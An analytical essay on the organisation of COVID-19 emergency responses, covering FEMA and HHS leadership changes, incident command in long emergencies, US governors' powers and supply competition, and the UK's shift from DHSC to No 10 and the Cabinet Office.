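The committee's majority staff concluded that the repeated changes of leadership contributed to poor coordination, avoidable delay and a lack of accountability. They worked for the committee's Democratic chairman, Gary Peters, and were investigating a Republican administration. They interviewed witnesses a year or more after the events, and many of those witnesses had an agency's reputation to protect. But the witnesses included Trump appointees, and one of them, McGowan, made one of the harshest criticisms: "You would never fight a war that way."

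Many witnesses nevertheless thought that FEMA's arrival was an improvement. Bibo, a FEMA official, said that the agency had made sense of a chaotic environment. Similar statements from HHS carry more weight because they credit another agency. Steve Adams, who ran the stockpile, said that urgent requests for protective equipment now went through one centre where the right people saw them, instead of through several layers of approval. Nicholas Uehlecke, a former adviser to Azar, said that the move had to happen because buying supplies had become the main task and FEMA had the resources. Yeskey pointed out that HHS could not coordinate a department such as Education, while FEMA had the experience and the tools.

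Sending every request to FEMA brought some order, but the agency could not always say afterwards what it had done with them. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021) gives an example from the computer system FEMA used to handle requests. On 28 March a state asked for 6 million N95 masks. FEMA approved 4.5 million and recorded the delivery of 1.4 million, and its officials could not tell the auditors what had happened to the rest of the request. FEMA also had no documented process for allocating protective equipment, though it had one for ventilators.

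Others complained that FEMA had come in too late. At a hearing in July 2020, Representative Xochitl Torres Small noted that FEMA was appointed more than six weeks after the White House formed the task force, and said the delay put the agency at a disadvantage. California's emergency services director, Mark Ghilarducci, also mentioned how late FEMA had taken over, but praised how hard it had worked to be responsive. The complaint is fair about money, since FEMA could not use the Disaster Relief Fund until there was a declaration, but weaker about staff, since FEMA had been sending people to HHS since February.

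It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from making FEMA the lead agency, because the government also declared an emergency, opened FEMA's fund and moved HHS's teams into FEMA's operations centre, all within a week. That summer, GAO described the two agencies' roles as complementary, with FEMA concentrating on moving supplies and people. Trump's letter of 13 March, which kept HHS in the lead, might have produced much the same division of labour, but that arrangement lasted only five days, and the people working under it spent them arguing about what it meant.

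### The return to HHS

FEMA needed to prepare for the hurricane season, and in May and June the government began moving work back to HHS. On 15 June the operational task forces that FEMA had taken over in March became five working groups under HHS. HHS also took over parts of medical supply management, and the Defense Logistics Agency, the military's supply organisation, took over some of the buying.

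This handover was slower than the one in March but not much clearer. In September, GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) recommended that HHS immediately document who was responsible for the supply work it was taking back, including what help it would still get from other departments. Shortages continued. In July and August, officials from seven of the eight states GAO interviewed reported past or continuing shortages of testing supplies. States were also having trouble tracking their requests to the federal government.

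HHS and DHS objected to the draft recommendations. GAO revised them, but HHS still disagreed with the one about roles. GAO eventually closed that recommendation as implemented because of steps taken in 2021. In May, HHS signed an agreement with the Defense Department for continued help with buying. In September, more than a year after the supply work had returned to HHS, the administration published a supply strategy with HHS as the lead agency.

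In January 2021 President Joe Biden set up a White House COVID-19 Response Team under Jeffrey Zients, which returned coordination to the president's own staff. FEMA remained involved, and its operations centre stayed at the highest level of activation for 426 days, until May 2021. In February 2022 Lee and colleagues still described FEMA's role in the response as "active and leading".

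## Incident command in an emergency that lasts for months

FEMA's coordination centre, which spent 426 days at its highest level of activation, is organised on principles that California firefighters developed in the 1970s. After a summer of fires too large for any single fire company, they designed the incident command system, a standard chain of command with fixed functions and planning cycles for running an emergency response. The system is better suited to a fire, which has a visible edge and usually burns out within weeks, than to COVID-19, which had no such edge and went on for years.

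### How the system works

Ansell and Keller (2014), in *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, describe how a response starts. The senior officer arriving at a fire becomes the incident commander and sets up a basic organisation, and everyone who comes later gets a place in it. Command may pass to somebody with more experience and authority, but only one person holds it at a time. Four sections report to the commander:

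- Operations does the work itself, such as fighting the fire and evacuating houses.
- Planning tracks the situation and the available resources, and prepares what comes next.
- Logistics provides food, transport, radios and buildings.
- Finance and administration handles purchases, working hours and claims.

Three more officers, for public information, safety and liaison with other agencies, also answer directly to the commander.

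Under the rule of unity of command, each person takes orders from only one supervisor. A second rule limits the span of control, the number of people or units that one supervisor manages. Planners write an incident action plan that sets objectives for a fixed operational period, and they write a new one when the period ends. The CDC's first plan for the 2009 influenza pandemic covered 22 to 24 April.

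The system can grow fast. In one 13-day California wildfire, about 65 people were on their way within three minutes of the first call and more than 950 within 80 minutes. Over 7,000 firefighters from 458 agencies in 12 states eventually took part.

Agencies that share legal authority over an incident can use unified command, in which their leaders act jointly as commander and agree on one set of objectives. Everybody below them still works in a single organisation. In an American disaster, the leaders are typically a coordinating officer from FEMA and one from the state. The arrangement works only if they agree, because neither can overrule the other.

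After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the federal government made the Incident Command System part of the National Incident Management System. All federal agencies must use the national system, and so must any state, local, tribal or private body that accepts federal preparedness money.

### The staffing arithmetic

If every supervisor has five subordinates, a thousand front-line responders need 200 supervisors. Above them are another 40, then 8, then 2, who report to the commander. That makes 251 supervisors in five levels, including the commander, and a question that only the commander can answer passes through four people on its way up. With ten subordinates each, 111 supervisors in three levels would be enough, but each would have twice as many people to watch. Size alone is manageable, because the same five levels could direct up to 3,125 front-line responders.

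A longer emergency takes more people to staff each post. FEMA's centre works around the clock at Level 1, its highest level, and 12 hours a day at Level 2, James Kendra of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center told Connecticut Public (2020). A Level 1 post therefore needs two people a day on 12-hour shifts. If each deployment lasts 14 days, covering one post for 426 days takes 31 people in succession on each shift, with 30 handovers between them, for a total of 62 deployments.

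| Length of the emergency | Deployments per post (14 days each) | Handovers per shift | Deployments per post (28 days each) | Handovers per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 78 days | 12 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 426 days | 62 | 30 | 32 | 15 |

The first row is the California wildfire, in which the same person could have held a post from start to finish. The second is the centre's previous record for days of activation in one year, set in 2017 according to HSToday. In the third, the last person to hold a post inherits the work of 30 predecessors.

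Deploying people for four weeks instead of two halves the number of handovers but wears them out. Someone who works twelve hours a day with no days off works 168 hours in two weeks and 336 in four. Having each newcomer work alongside their predecessor for a day would make handovers safer, but it would add 60 working days per post.

FEMA's published figures show why its centre was hard to staff. According to FEMA, the centre spent 300 days of 2020 on the pandemic, and more than 5,300 staff deployed to support the operations. As an illustration, filling a hundred round-the-clock posts with 14-day deployments would have taken 4,400 deployments over that time. FEMA already had over 5,000 people deployed on 43 other disasters before it activated the centre for COVID-19. In its review, FEMA concluded that it had not been prepared to staff the centre for a long national emergency. It blamed the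 need for specialised skills and how it managed its workforce, and said that staff would need more mental health support.

Lee and colleagues report that the centre dropped to Level III on 19 May 2021, and FEMA's *Daily Ops Briefing* (2021) for 24 May lists it as still activated for COVID-19. Some states kept their own centres running for longer. Minnesota Department of Public Safety's *The longest job you never knew about* (2021) records that the state's centre was fully activated for 475 days, working online for some of that time.

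### How the CDC adapted the system

Public health officials had doubts about incident command, a system designed for fighting fires, and one of them asked Ansell and Keller, "Are we firemen now?" The CDC had traditionally organised its emergency responses around teams of experts. Its SARS response in 2003 began with nine teams and grew to 15, plus several ad hoc groups, all under one leadership team. The operations team had about five people, while the average team had 18. The CDC tried incident command during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but its staff were not adept at it and the attempt caused confusion.

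When a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in April 2009, the CDC fully activated its emergency operations within two weeks of finding the first two cases. It used the standard incident command structure during the spring wave but had reorganized by late August. Specialists who had advised the planning section now reported directly to the incident manager in five task forces: epidemiology and laboratory work, community mitigation, medical care and countermeasures, vaccine, and state coordination. Operations, planning, logistics and finance became support services under a chief of staff.

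The CDC made this change because its main job in a pandemic is to supply knowledge, while hospitals and local health departments do most of the front-line work. A new deputy incident manager oversaw four units that helped with this:

- The joint information center dealt with the press and public, and tried to correct rumours.
- Team B, a panel of outside experts, tested the CDC's thinking in conference calls. Its chairman, David Sencer, had run the agency during the swine flu episode of 1976.
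- The policy unit took draft guidance from office to office for approval and answered requests from HHS, Congress and the White House.
- The plans decision unit, staffed by former military planners, worked through options for the leadership.

The planners struggled to fit in, and told the researchers that "scientists do not like to plan". By November their unit was fairly inactive, and about 90 per cent of its topics came from the incident manager or the deputy. One of its staff thought the unit mattered because most people were too busy with short-term needs to think further ahead. If so, the CDC had weakened its ability to plan ahead, which is what a long emergency most requires.

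Ansell and Keller had two researchers inside the CDC in the autumn of 2009, who attended or listened to daily meetings, interviewed staff and read the action plans. Ansell and Keller concluded that the CDC had adapted the system successfully, and the head of the policy unit agreed that it worked better than the old approach, which had been "too ad hoc". The study covers only one agency, and most of its evidence comes from the researcher who sat in the policy unit, which the CDC had itself added to the system. It shows that the new structure suited the people working in it, but it did not measure whether guidance came out sooner or was any better. *Conceptual framework for understanding incident management systems during public health emergencies* is an attempt to provide a basis for such measurements, so that evaluators can look beyond whether an agency followed the official structure.

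The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee dates the activation of federal emergency operations centres for COVID-19 to January 2020. Even the most senior posts changed hands during the response. Anne Schuchat, for example, took over the CDC's response some time after it began.

### Eight task forces in FEMA's centre

HHS had also organised its COVID-19 response around expert task forces. When FEMA took over, it inherited eight of them, covering community testing sites, laboratory diagnostics, data, healthcare resilience, medical countermeasures, supply chains, community mitigation and the continuity of essential government functions. Several closely resembled the CDC's task forces of 2009. The CDC had rebuilt its structure around its task forces, but FEMA had to attach the ones it inherited to a centre that already had a full set of sections.

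The experts who ran the task forces came mainly from HHS, the Defense Department and other agencies, and few had much experience of the centre or incident command. Each task force had its own staff for planning and tracking the situation, although the centre had sections for both. Lee and colleagues describe the task forces as operating in parallel with the centre's own functions. The only guidance on how they should work together was an organisation chart that showed both reporting to the Unified Coordination Group, the small FEMA and HHS body that made decisions about scarce supplies.

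FEMA's reviewers heard about the results from staff:

- Most task forces had one leader from FEMA and one from HHS. Nobody was sure whether the two were equals, whether one was the deputy, or whether the FEMA leader managed only FEMA's people. Staff received conflicting orders, which unity of command is supposed to prevent.
- The supply chain task force and the centre's resource section appeared to have similar responsibilities. The people tracking the situation did not know which questions to send to which.
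- The task forces' roles in the centre remained undefined for two to three weeks, longer than the whole California wildfire lasted.
- Staff were asked every day for items for the Unified Coordination Group's agenda, but did not know which decisions had to go to the group and which they could make themselves.

FEMA had never set up a unified group at this level. FEMA's administrator described himself as the group's co-chair, but according to the agency's review, FEMA led it. Senior leaders told the reviewers that they fully understood what belonged on the group's agenda.

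Some of the fixes were simple. FEMA assigned planning specialists to each task force, and from 20 March the head of the centre held a daily call with all the agency's regions. The centre's operations cell had at first handled questions about FEMA's own workforce, such as safety guidance, as well as the national response. The administrator gave those questions to a separate team of about eight people so that the cell could concentrate on operations.

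FEMA based its review on 244 interviews, 44 debriefings and 14 surveys with 7,358 responses. It judged that the task forces had managed their work successfully and that most of the confusion had faded as people learned their roles. FEMA was assessing itself and had little to gain from publishing complaints, so the complaints are more convincing than the praise.

Its main remedy was to promote incident command in other agencies, so that their experts would fit in more easily next time. This assumes that the task forces should adapt to the centre. The CDC's experience suggests instead that an emergency that depends on specialist knowledge may need a centre built around its specialists. Either approach would probably have been better than running both structures side by side. But training would not have settled which agency was responsible for what. The DHS Office of Inspector General recommended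 that FEMA and HHS issue guidance defining agencies' roles in a pandemic under a Stafford Act declaration.

### Disputed aims and no boundary

A more basic objection is that incident command is designed for emergencies with a settled policy and a bounded site. At a wildfire, everyone agrees that the fire should be put out, and the fire has a known location. In a pandemic, people disagree about how much disruption to accept to slow the disease, and cases appear everywhere at once. A chain of command works well for carrying out a decision to open test sites, but it provides no method for deciding whether to close schools.

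Some evidence suggests that an emergency's boundaries affect whether responders form a unified command. Ansell and Keller cite a 2006 review by Buck, Trainor and Aguirre of disasters involving many jurisdictions. Responders formed a unified command after the Oklahoma City bombing, the attack on the Pentagon and the Northridge earthquake, but never did after the attack on the World Trade Center, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* or Hurricane Floyd. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre thought a unified command was more likely where responders had trained in the system and the event had a clear perimeter.

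Defenders of the system reply that it was always meant to be adaptable. *Learning from the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic Response* (2020), a guest post on an emergency management blog, answers Ansell and Keller by arguing that a modular organisation can quickly take in specialists and expand or contract as an incident changes. Ansell and Keller accept that the system is flexible and credit that flexibility for the CDC's success. But they argue that the CDC reversed which parts did the main work and which supported them, a bigger change than adding a unit.

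The obvious ways to adapt incident command to an emergency that lasts for months are to plan staff rotations and to set up a separate group for policy. Rotation depends mostly on having enough people and money. An agency can calculate in advance how many trained staff each post will need, but it must then find them while other disasters continue.

A policy group is harder to get right. The CDC's policy unit got guidance approved and kept political overseers informed, but it did not choose the aims of the national response. The Unified Coordination Group did decide who got scarce supplies, but its staff did not know which questions to send it. FEMA recommended that any future group have a written charter that says when to activate the group and when to consult it. A charter would help with decisions that federal agencies are entitled to make.

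Neither adaptation gives the response a boundary. The CDC needs an invitation from a state or local government to take part in operations there, and states do not have to follow its recommendations. A federal incident commander can run a federal organisation for as long as its staff can keep working, but has to persuade governors to cooperate.

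## What US governors did and what the plans had left to them

US governors can close schools, shops and restaurants without federal approval. States hold police powers, a general authority to protect residents' health and safety, and the federal government has no equivalent. Sherman's (2020) PolitiFact fact-check, *Trump’s ridiculous statement about “total” authority neglects Constitution*, cites legal experts who say that presidents do not gain total power over the states even in a pandemic.

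Federal emergency doctrine follows the same division. FEMA's administrators often say that a response works best when it is "locally executed, state-managed, and federally supported". Lee and colleagues explain that the federal government is supposed to step in only when an incident exceeds what states and localities can handle, and generally only after a governor asks. Trump's emergency declaration of 13 March 2020 was unusual because it covered the whole country and he made it without waiting for requests. Presidents had previously used the power to act without a request for incidents involving federal property.

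### Who was supposed to do what

States had always decided whether to close businesses and order people to stay at home. Governors could also tell hospitals to postpone routine operations or add beds, and they shared decisions about schools with local officials. The federal government's role in these decisions was to give advice, and in September 2020 GAO found that parts of the CDC's guidance on reopening schools were inconsistent.

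States expected the federal government to control the country's borders, run the national stockpile and share out scarce supplies. They also had reason to think testing was a federal job. Through January and February the only tests available were the CDC's, and only people who met its narrow criteria could get one. By 29 February the CDC had tested fewer than 1,200 people, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Six weeks later, Trump told reporters that testing was up to the states.

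The phrase "federally supported" doesn't specify who buys masks during a shortage or who decides which states get them.

### Stay-at-home orders

Puerto Rico ordered its residents to stay at home on 15 March, the day before the White House made its first broad attempt to slow the spread nationwide. California was the first state to issue an order, on 19 March. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders* (Moreland, Herlihy et al.), a study by the CDC and the Georgia Tech Research Institute, counted the orders up to the end of May. Of 56 jurisdictions (the states, five territories and the District of Columbia), 42 issued mandatory orders, which covered 73 per cent of US counties. Eight only advised people to stay at home. American Samoa, Arkansas, Connecticut, Nebraska, North Dakota and Wyoming did neither, by the researchers' reading of the legal texts. Alaska was the first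 state to end its order, on 24 April, and eight jurisdictions kept theirs for at least some residents beyond 31 May.

The researchers then used location data from phones and other devices to see whether people moved around less. They measured the share of devices in each county that stayed all day within 150 metres of their usual overnight location, and compared the 28 days before an order with the 28 days after it. Movement fell in 97.6 per cent of the 2,351 counties with data. It rose again when orders ended.

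One state's decisions also seemed to affect movement in others. In the two weeks after California's order, movement fell in counties elsewhere that had no mandatory state order. After Alaska lifted its order, movement rose in states that still had theirs. People may be responding to what other states do, in which case one governor's decision to reopen makes another's order less effective.

But the California result also weakens the main finding. If people stayed at home without a state order, something else was keeping them there, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the orders from the effects of school closures, cancelled sport and alarming news. Moreland and colleagues acknowledge these other influences. They did not measure cases or deaths, so their study can't show whether leaving the decision to each governor led to more deaths or fewer.

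### The claim of "total" authority

On 13 April, Democratic governors on both coasts announced that they would coordinate their reopening. California, Oregon and Washington formed one group and several northeastern states another, with about 100 million people between them. Good Morning America reported that Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, had promised a "geographically coordinated" plan. Such pacts make sense where people cross state lines to work or shop, since closing bars in one state achieves less if bars just across the state line are open. Each governor still kept the final decision. A group of Midwestern states, some with Republican governors, formed a similar pact later that week.

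Trump insisted that the decision was his, though it belonged to the governors. Asked at his briefing that day about governors' stay-at-home orders, he replied that a president's authority "is total". When a reporter asked which part of the Constitution gave him this power, he said there were "numerous provisions" and offered to supply a legal brief. In the same briefing, he said that states were supposed to buy their own supplies and do their own testing, work that many governors wanted him to take on. The American Presidency Project's online archive has the transcript.

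Colvin, Miller and Mulvihill (2020) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump claims he has 'total' authority over reopening economy*, that governors of both parties objected. Cuomo said the Constitution was ambiguous about many things but not about this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. California Governor Gavin Newsom avoided the argument and published six factors that would guide his state's reopening.

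Trump dropped his claim to "total" authority over governors in just 24 hours, according to *Trump's stunning reversal on 'total' authority claim over governors*, an ABC News analysis by Gittleson and Phelps (2020). On 16 April he told governors by phone that they would "call [their] own shots", according to a recording described by Business Insider. That day the White House published guidelines for reopening in three phases, with benchmarks for new cases, testing and hospital capacity. Miller, Suderman and Freking of the Associated Press reported that the first phase advised against gatherings of more than 10 people and the second raised the limit to 50. Governors of both parties said they would move at their own pace.

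Trump still spoke as if states needed his permission to stay closed. In The American Presidency Project's *Remarks at a White House Coronavirus Task Force Press Briefing* (2020), he says of states that need to remain closed, "we will allow them to do that". The next day he tweeted that it was time to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, which CNN's *Erin Burnett Outfront* (2020) took as apparent support for protests against stay-at-home orders. He could not cancel a governor's order, but he could make it harder to enforce. He was also right about supplies when he said on 13 April that governors needed the federal government "one way or the other".

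### Buying against one another

On 16 March Trump advised governors to look for ventilators and respirators themselves, saying that buying directly would always be faster. On 19 March he told them that FEMA was now in charge. The same day, he said that the federal government was not "a shipping clerk" and that governors were supposed to do much of the buying.

This advice depends on suppliers having stock, and in March 2020 they had very little. The United States relied on foreign sources for at least 80 per cent of its surgical masks, gowns and gloves, China had taken control of its own production, and other countries had restricted exports. A state could get more masks by outbidding another, but this didn't increase the national supply. Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, later called the competition a "bidding war". Cuomo compared buying ventilators to being on eBay with all the other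 states, and complained that FEMA was bidding too. Michigan's health department told the Senate committee that the federal government, states and private companies were all competing for the same supplies.

Federal officials did not always recognise the problem. In mid-March the Food and Drug Administration told Rick Bright, who ran the HHS office that develops vaccines and drugs, of a severe shortage of testing swabs. A major producer was in Lombardy, which was under lockdown. Yet on 18 March Brett Giroir, who was in charge of testing at HHS, texted Azar that there was no shortage and that HHS just needed to "channel states to the commercial market".

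In April, Larry Hogan, the Republican governor of Maryland, bought 500,000 tests for his state from LabGenomics, a South Korean company, for about $9 million. His Korean-born wife, Yumi Hogan, helped with the purchase. The first batch was unusable, and Maryland had to pay extra for replacements. A determined governor could buy tests abroad, but few governors had such connections, and a state buying on its own had to find out for itself whether the goods worked.

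The alternative was to wait for the national stockpile. New York first requested protective equipment on 6 March and received its first shipment 13 days later. California waited eight days. The stockpile was still allocating equipment by population. By 29 March, South Dakota had recorded 90 cases and no deaths, and New Jersey almost 150 times as many cases and over 200 deaths, but New Jersey got less than four times as many N95 respirators in the stockpile's March shipments. It also got about 375,000 fewer surgical masks than it had requested, while Louisiana got about 382,000 more than it had requested.

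HHS had considered a better plan, set out in slides dated 11 March, to distribute a quarter of the supplies by population, send a quarter to areas of intense transmission, and keep half in reserve. HHS could not tell the committee why it had dropped the plan.

Delivery drivers called Michigan officials between one and three in the morning to say they would arrive in a few hours, and nobody knew what was in the trucks until staff had unloaded them. Washington State received some unusable testing supplies and had to set up its own operation to repackage others.

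FEMA said that state officials had overestimated their needs. That is plausible, since a state that expects to receive a fifth of what it requests has good reason to request more. The unfilled percentage of a request is therefore a poor measure of how many masks the state lacked. The comparison between South Dakota and New Jersey is stronger evidence because it is based on cases and deaths instead of requests.

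### Why mutual aid broke down

States normally help one another in disasters. All 50 belong to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996. It lets a state hit by a hurricane, for example, borrow people and equipment from other states, though the lending states may hold back whatever they need for their own protection.

Suppose ten states have 1,000 ventilators each, and each needs 500 in normal times and 2,000 at the peak of an outbreak. If one state is at its peak, it is 1,000 short and the other nine have 4,500 to spare between them. If all ten peak together, they are 10,000 short and none has any to lend, even though they have the same equipment and the same agreement to share it.

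In spring 2020, Trump declared major disasters in every state and territory within weeks, the first time such declarations had been in force across the whole country at once. Federal help also comes from a limited pool. In August 2021, FEMA was telling states that wanted federal medical staff to try other measures first, such as bringing back retirees.

States can resume sharing supplies once their outbreaks no longer peak at the same time. A White House fact sheet that accompanied the reopening guidelines, The American Presidency Project's *President Donald J. Trump Is Beginning the Next Phase*, reports that New York, California, Washington and Oregon had been able to send extra ventilators elsewhere. The White House was defending its own record, but the pattern is what one would expect, since a ventilator can go to another state when a patient no longer needs it. Most masks can't be passed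 on after use, so mutual aid was bound to help less with the supplies that ran out first.

### A gap in leadership, or federalism at work?

Different parts of the record support two views of what governors did. One is that they filled a gap because nobody in Washington was clearly leading, and the other is that the system worked as intended, with states managing the response and the federal government backing them up.

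On closures, the second view is mostly right. Governors had the legal power to order them and used it within days of one another, and the outbreak in Wyoming was different from the one in New York. A clearer federal lead agency could not have ordered restaurants to close, but it could have given steadier advice. The president could also have refrained from encouraging protests against orders that he had just told governors were theirs to make. The phone data suggest that people respond to what happens in other states, which is an argument for coordination. The regional pacts were an attempt to coordinate without the federal government.

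On supplies, the first view fits better. Doctrine calls for federal help when states can't cope, and by late March none of the hardest-hit states could. Hogan and Gretchen Whitmer, the Democratic governor of Michigan, wrote on 30 March that tests and medical supplies were short and that the federal government had to take extraordinary steps. Only the federal government could place orders large enough to expand production for the whole country, and it could legally put its contracts ahead of other customers'.

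Trump argued in his defence that states should have built their own stockpiles and that most had not. He had a point about preparation, but the argument was little help in March, because a state without a stockpile could build one only by taking supplies that another state also needed.

A single federal buyer would have stopped the bidding but not the shortage. On 21 March HHS signed contracts for 598 million N95 respirators, but deliveries did not begin until May, and less than two per cent of the total arrived that month. HHS would have had to order in January or February to make much difference in the spring. Central buying also does not settle who gets what, as the stockpile's shipments to South Dakota had shown. In May the northeastern states agreed to buy protective equipment together so that at least they would not bid against one another.

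Those involved drew different lessons. The National Homeland Security Consortium, which speaks for state and local officials among others, asked for "top-down guidance from the federal government" and a single official federal voice, even though many of its members would receive that guidance. Other policy experts cited by Lee and colleagues thought that more coordination among states and localities might help as much.

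### Courts and legislatures push back

Governors ended 2020 with less freedom to act alone. In May, Wisconsin's supreme court voted four to three to strike down the state's stay-at-home order because the state's health secretary had issued it without following the procedure for making rules. In October, Michigan's supreme court ruled that a 1945 law Whitmer had relied on gave the governor too much of the legislature's power. Her health department soon issued many of the same restrictions, using power it still had under a different law.

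The US Supreme Court also limited governors' powers in November 2020, when it blocked New York's caps on attendance at religious services. It objected that the caps treated churches and synagogues more harshly than many businesses, but it did not dispute that states could restrict gatherings in a pandemic.

Legislatures mostly tried to limit how long emergencies could last. In early 2021, Kentucky's legislature overrode the governor's veto to pass a law that ends many emergency orders after 30 days unless legislators extend them. That May, Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature approves an extension.

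Supporters of these limits argue that a governor should not be able to rule by emergency order for a year, and COVID-19 gave them good reason to think so. But a state's policy may now depend on a vote in the fourth or fifth week of an outbreak, just when hospitals are filling up. An agreement between a federal lead agency and a governor may therefore end before the emergency does. None of these changes moved the power to close businesses from the states to the federal government.

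## The UK's lead department and the move to No 10

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) was the UK's lead department for a pandemic but, like HHS during Crimson Contagion, it had no power over the other departments whose help it needed. By early March 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was making the main decisions himself at 10 Downing Street (No 10), and by June a new team in the Cabinet Office was organising those decisions. Unlike the US government, the British government had no state governors to persuade, although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own governments.

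### The model as it stood in January 2020

The lead government department model long predated 2020. Under a government paper apparently from the early 2000s, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), every department had to plan, train and exercise for emergencies "within their field of responsibility". A department had to be ready to manage the first response for central government, limit the immediate effects and organise a plan for recovery. For example, when the tanker *Willy* ran aground, the transport department handled the incident with the coastguard agency and the local authority.

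By the same logic, DHSC was responsible for leading on pandemics. Under the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, a designated department leads the work of identifying serious risks and makes sure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery are in place. The 2011 influenza strategy, the main national plan for a pandemic, also put the health department in the lead. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the government abandoned that strategy during the COVID-19 response.

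*The Lead Government Department and its role*, guidance from the Cabinet Office's emergency planners in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, provided for monitoring and audits to keep preparation at "a uniformly high standard". Any such checks on DHSC failed to keep its preparation at that standard. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had accepted under oath that his department's preparation for a pandemic was seriously inadequate, as a lawyer reminded him in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023).

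One department cannot direct another because each secretary of state answers to Parliament for their own department. The permanent secretary, the official who runs the department, answers to that secretary of state. If Hancock wanted schools to close, he needed the agreement of the education secretary, who would have to defend the closure.

The Cabinet Office provided COBR (named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), the government's crisis committee, where the lead department could seek agreement. The prime minister or a senior minister chairs it, and ministers and senior officials from across government attend. In *Volume II* of her inquiry's Module 2 report, on how the UK's four governments made decisions, Hallett (2025) considers COBR the right body for the first phase of a possible pandemic, since the government may contain the virus before it needs anything larger. But she finds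 it better suited to short emergencies than to a crisis lasting many months.

### From Hancock to Johnson

Hancock chaired COBR's meetings on the virus in January and February because DHSC was the lead department. He later told the inquiry that the department was doing work that other departments or the centre of government should do in future. He had also described its duties as "vast and fast paced", on top of its usual business. Michael Gove, the minister for the Cabinet Office, agreed in his evidence that the government had asked too much of DHSC.

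Hancock seems to have wanted to lead the response, though. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his evening notes that in January Hancock had been "desperate to own & lead" it. A minister who wants the job may still find it too big for his department, and a model that gives him the job automatically makes it less likely that anyone will ask whether the department can handle it.

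Johnson began chairing COBR in early March. From then on he made the key strategic decisions, and the lead department model "fell away", as Hallett puts it. She thinks he should have been chairing COBR by 18 February at the latest, with the Cabinet Office leading the response. She considers the model "fatally flawed" as a way of responding to COVID-19, and several witnesses, including Hancock, also thought it inadequate for an emergency of this kind.

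### Four groups, then two committees

COBR could not manage the whole response for long, and the government had no structure ready for a long crisis, so it had to create one. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, recalled worries in March that the wrong people were attending meetings, that No 10 was operating without ministers, and that several groups were having much the same conversation.

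On 13 March Sir Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service, advised Johnson to set up four Ministerial Implementation Groups, for healthcare, public services, the economy and international issues. The groups started on 16 March with the power to take collective decisions, and their chairs brought problems to Johnson at a daily 9:15 meeting.

The groups had two serious faults. Their subjects overlapped, so ministers strayed into one another's work. They were also bad at holding departments to account, because each group's chairman was the minister whose work it was supposed to examine. Hancock, for example, chaired the healthcare group. In March Munira Mirza, who ran Johnson's policy unit, told Gove she feared DHSC was overwhelmed, but the group offered little chance to test what the department could deliver on ventilators and protective equipment. Gove accepted the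 danger of letting a department "mark its own homework". Johnson said he had tried to delegate, but many decisions were so difficult and sensitive that they came back to him anyway.

Johnson then caught the virus, and Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, deputised for him in April with no manual or guidance. Raab formed a "Quad" with Gove, Hancock and Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, and Johnson kept it going when he returned late that month. Johnson had decided on the first lockdown before he became ill, which Hallett attributes to good fortune. It is unclear who would have made the critical decisions if he had fallen ill in early or mid-March.

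In May, MacNamara and Martin Reynolds, Johnson's principal private secretary, reviewed the arrangements and recommended replacing the four groups with two Cabinet committees. The Covid-19 Strategy Committee (Covid-S) dealt with the overall approach, and the Covid-19 Operations Committee (Covid-O) with putting it into practice. Officials copied the design from committees that had managed the UK's exit from the European Union. Both new committees could take decisions on behalf of the Cabinet, and COBR no longer met regularly. The committees lasted until September 2022.

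The same review led to the Covid-19 Taskforce, a team of Cabinet Office officials which ran from late May 2020 until the end of March 2022. It developed the strategy, gathered data from across government, commissioned advice from scientists and served as the secretariat for both committees. Before it existed, DHSC argued for controlling the virus and the Treasury for opening the economy, and Johnson had to choose between them. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government decision-making, called this a "tug-of-war". Nobody then had the job of working out whether an early, strict measure might be better for both health and the economy by making later restrictions unnecessary.

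| Period | Deciding policy | Coordinating departments | Running operations | Speaking to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2020 | Ministers in COBR, under Hancock | DHSC, through COBR | DHSC | DHSC |
| Early March | Johnson, in COBR | The Cabinet Office, through COBR | DHSC | No 10, with DHSC |
| 16 March to May | Johnson at the 9:15 meeting, or Raab and the Quad while he was ill | The four ministerial groups | DHSC for health, other departments for their own services | No 10 |
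| From late May | Johnson, with the Quad and Covid-S | The taskforce and Covid-O | DHSC and other departments, with newly created bodies | No 10 |

Vallance thought the new system was more sensible and that ministers and officials gradually got better at asking scientists questions. MacNamara saw a disadvantage, because Taskforce officials were in effect arguing for a course of action in front of small committees, without the objections that civil servants and ministers from other departments would have raised. It is very unusual in Whitehall for one group to advise on decisions that affect every area of policy.

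Johnson and a few colleagues often made decisions that the full Cabinet then approved, sometimes just before they were announced publicly. Johnson and Sunak disputed this, saying that the Cabinet had taken the key decisions. But Sedwill recalled having to remind Johnson to involve his ministers in forming decisions as well as approving them, and Gove accepted that the Cabinet had sometimes been involved "too little, too late".

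### What DHSC told the centre

The inquiry found that Hancock assured No 10 and the Cabinet Office that DHSC was managing the crisis effectively when it was not. Officials at the centre of government began to doubt him in April 2020. MacNamara described repeatedly hearing that something was "absolutely fine" and then finding that it was very far from fine. Sedwill started double-checking whether programmes were on track. Vallance said Hancock had a habit of making claims too early, without evidence, and backtracking days later.

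Hallett also criticises Sir Christopher Wormald, then DHSC's permanent secretary, who knew what Hancock was saying and did not correct it. *Covid Inquiry*, an article for Civil Service World (Markson, 2025), reports that the inquiry concluded the assurances and the failure to correct them had "obscured reality".

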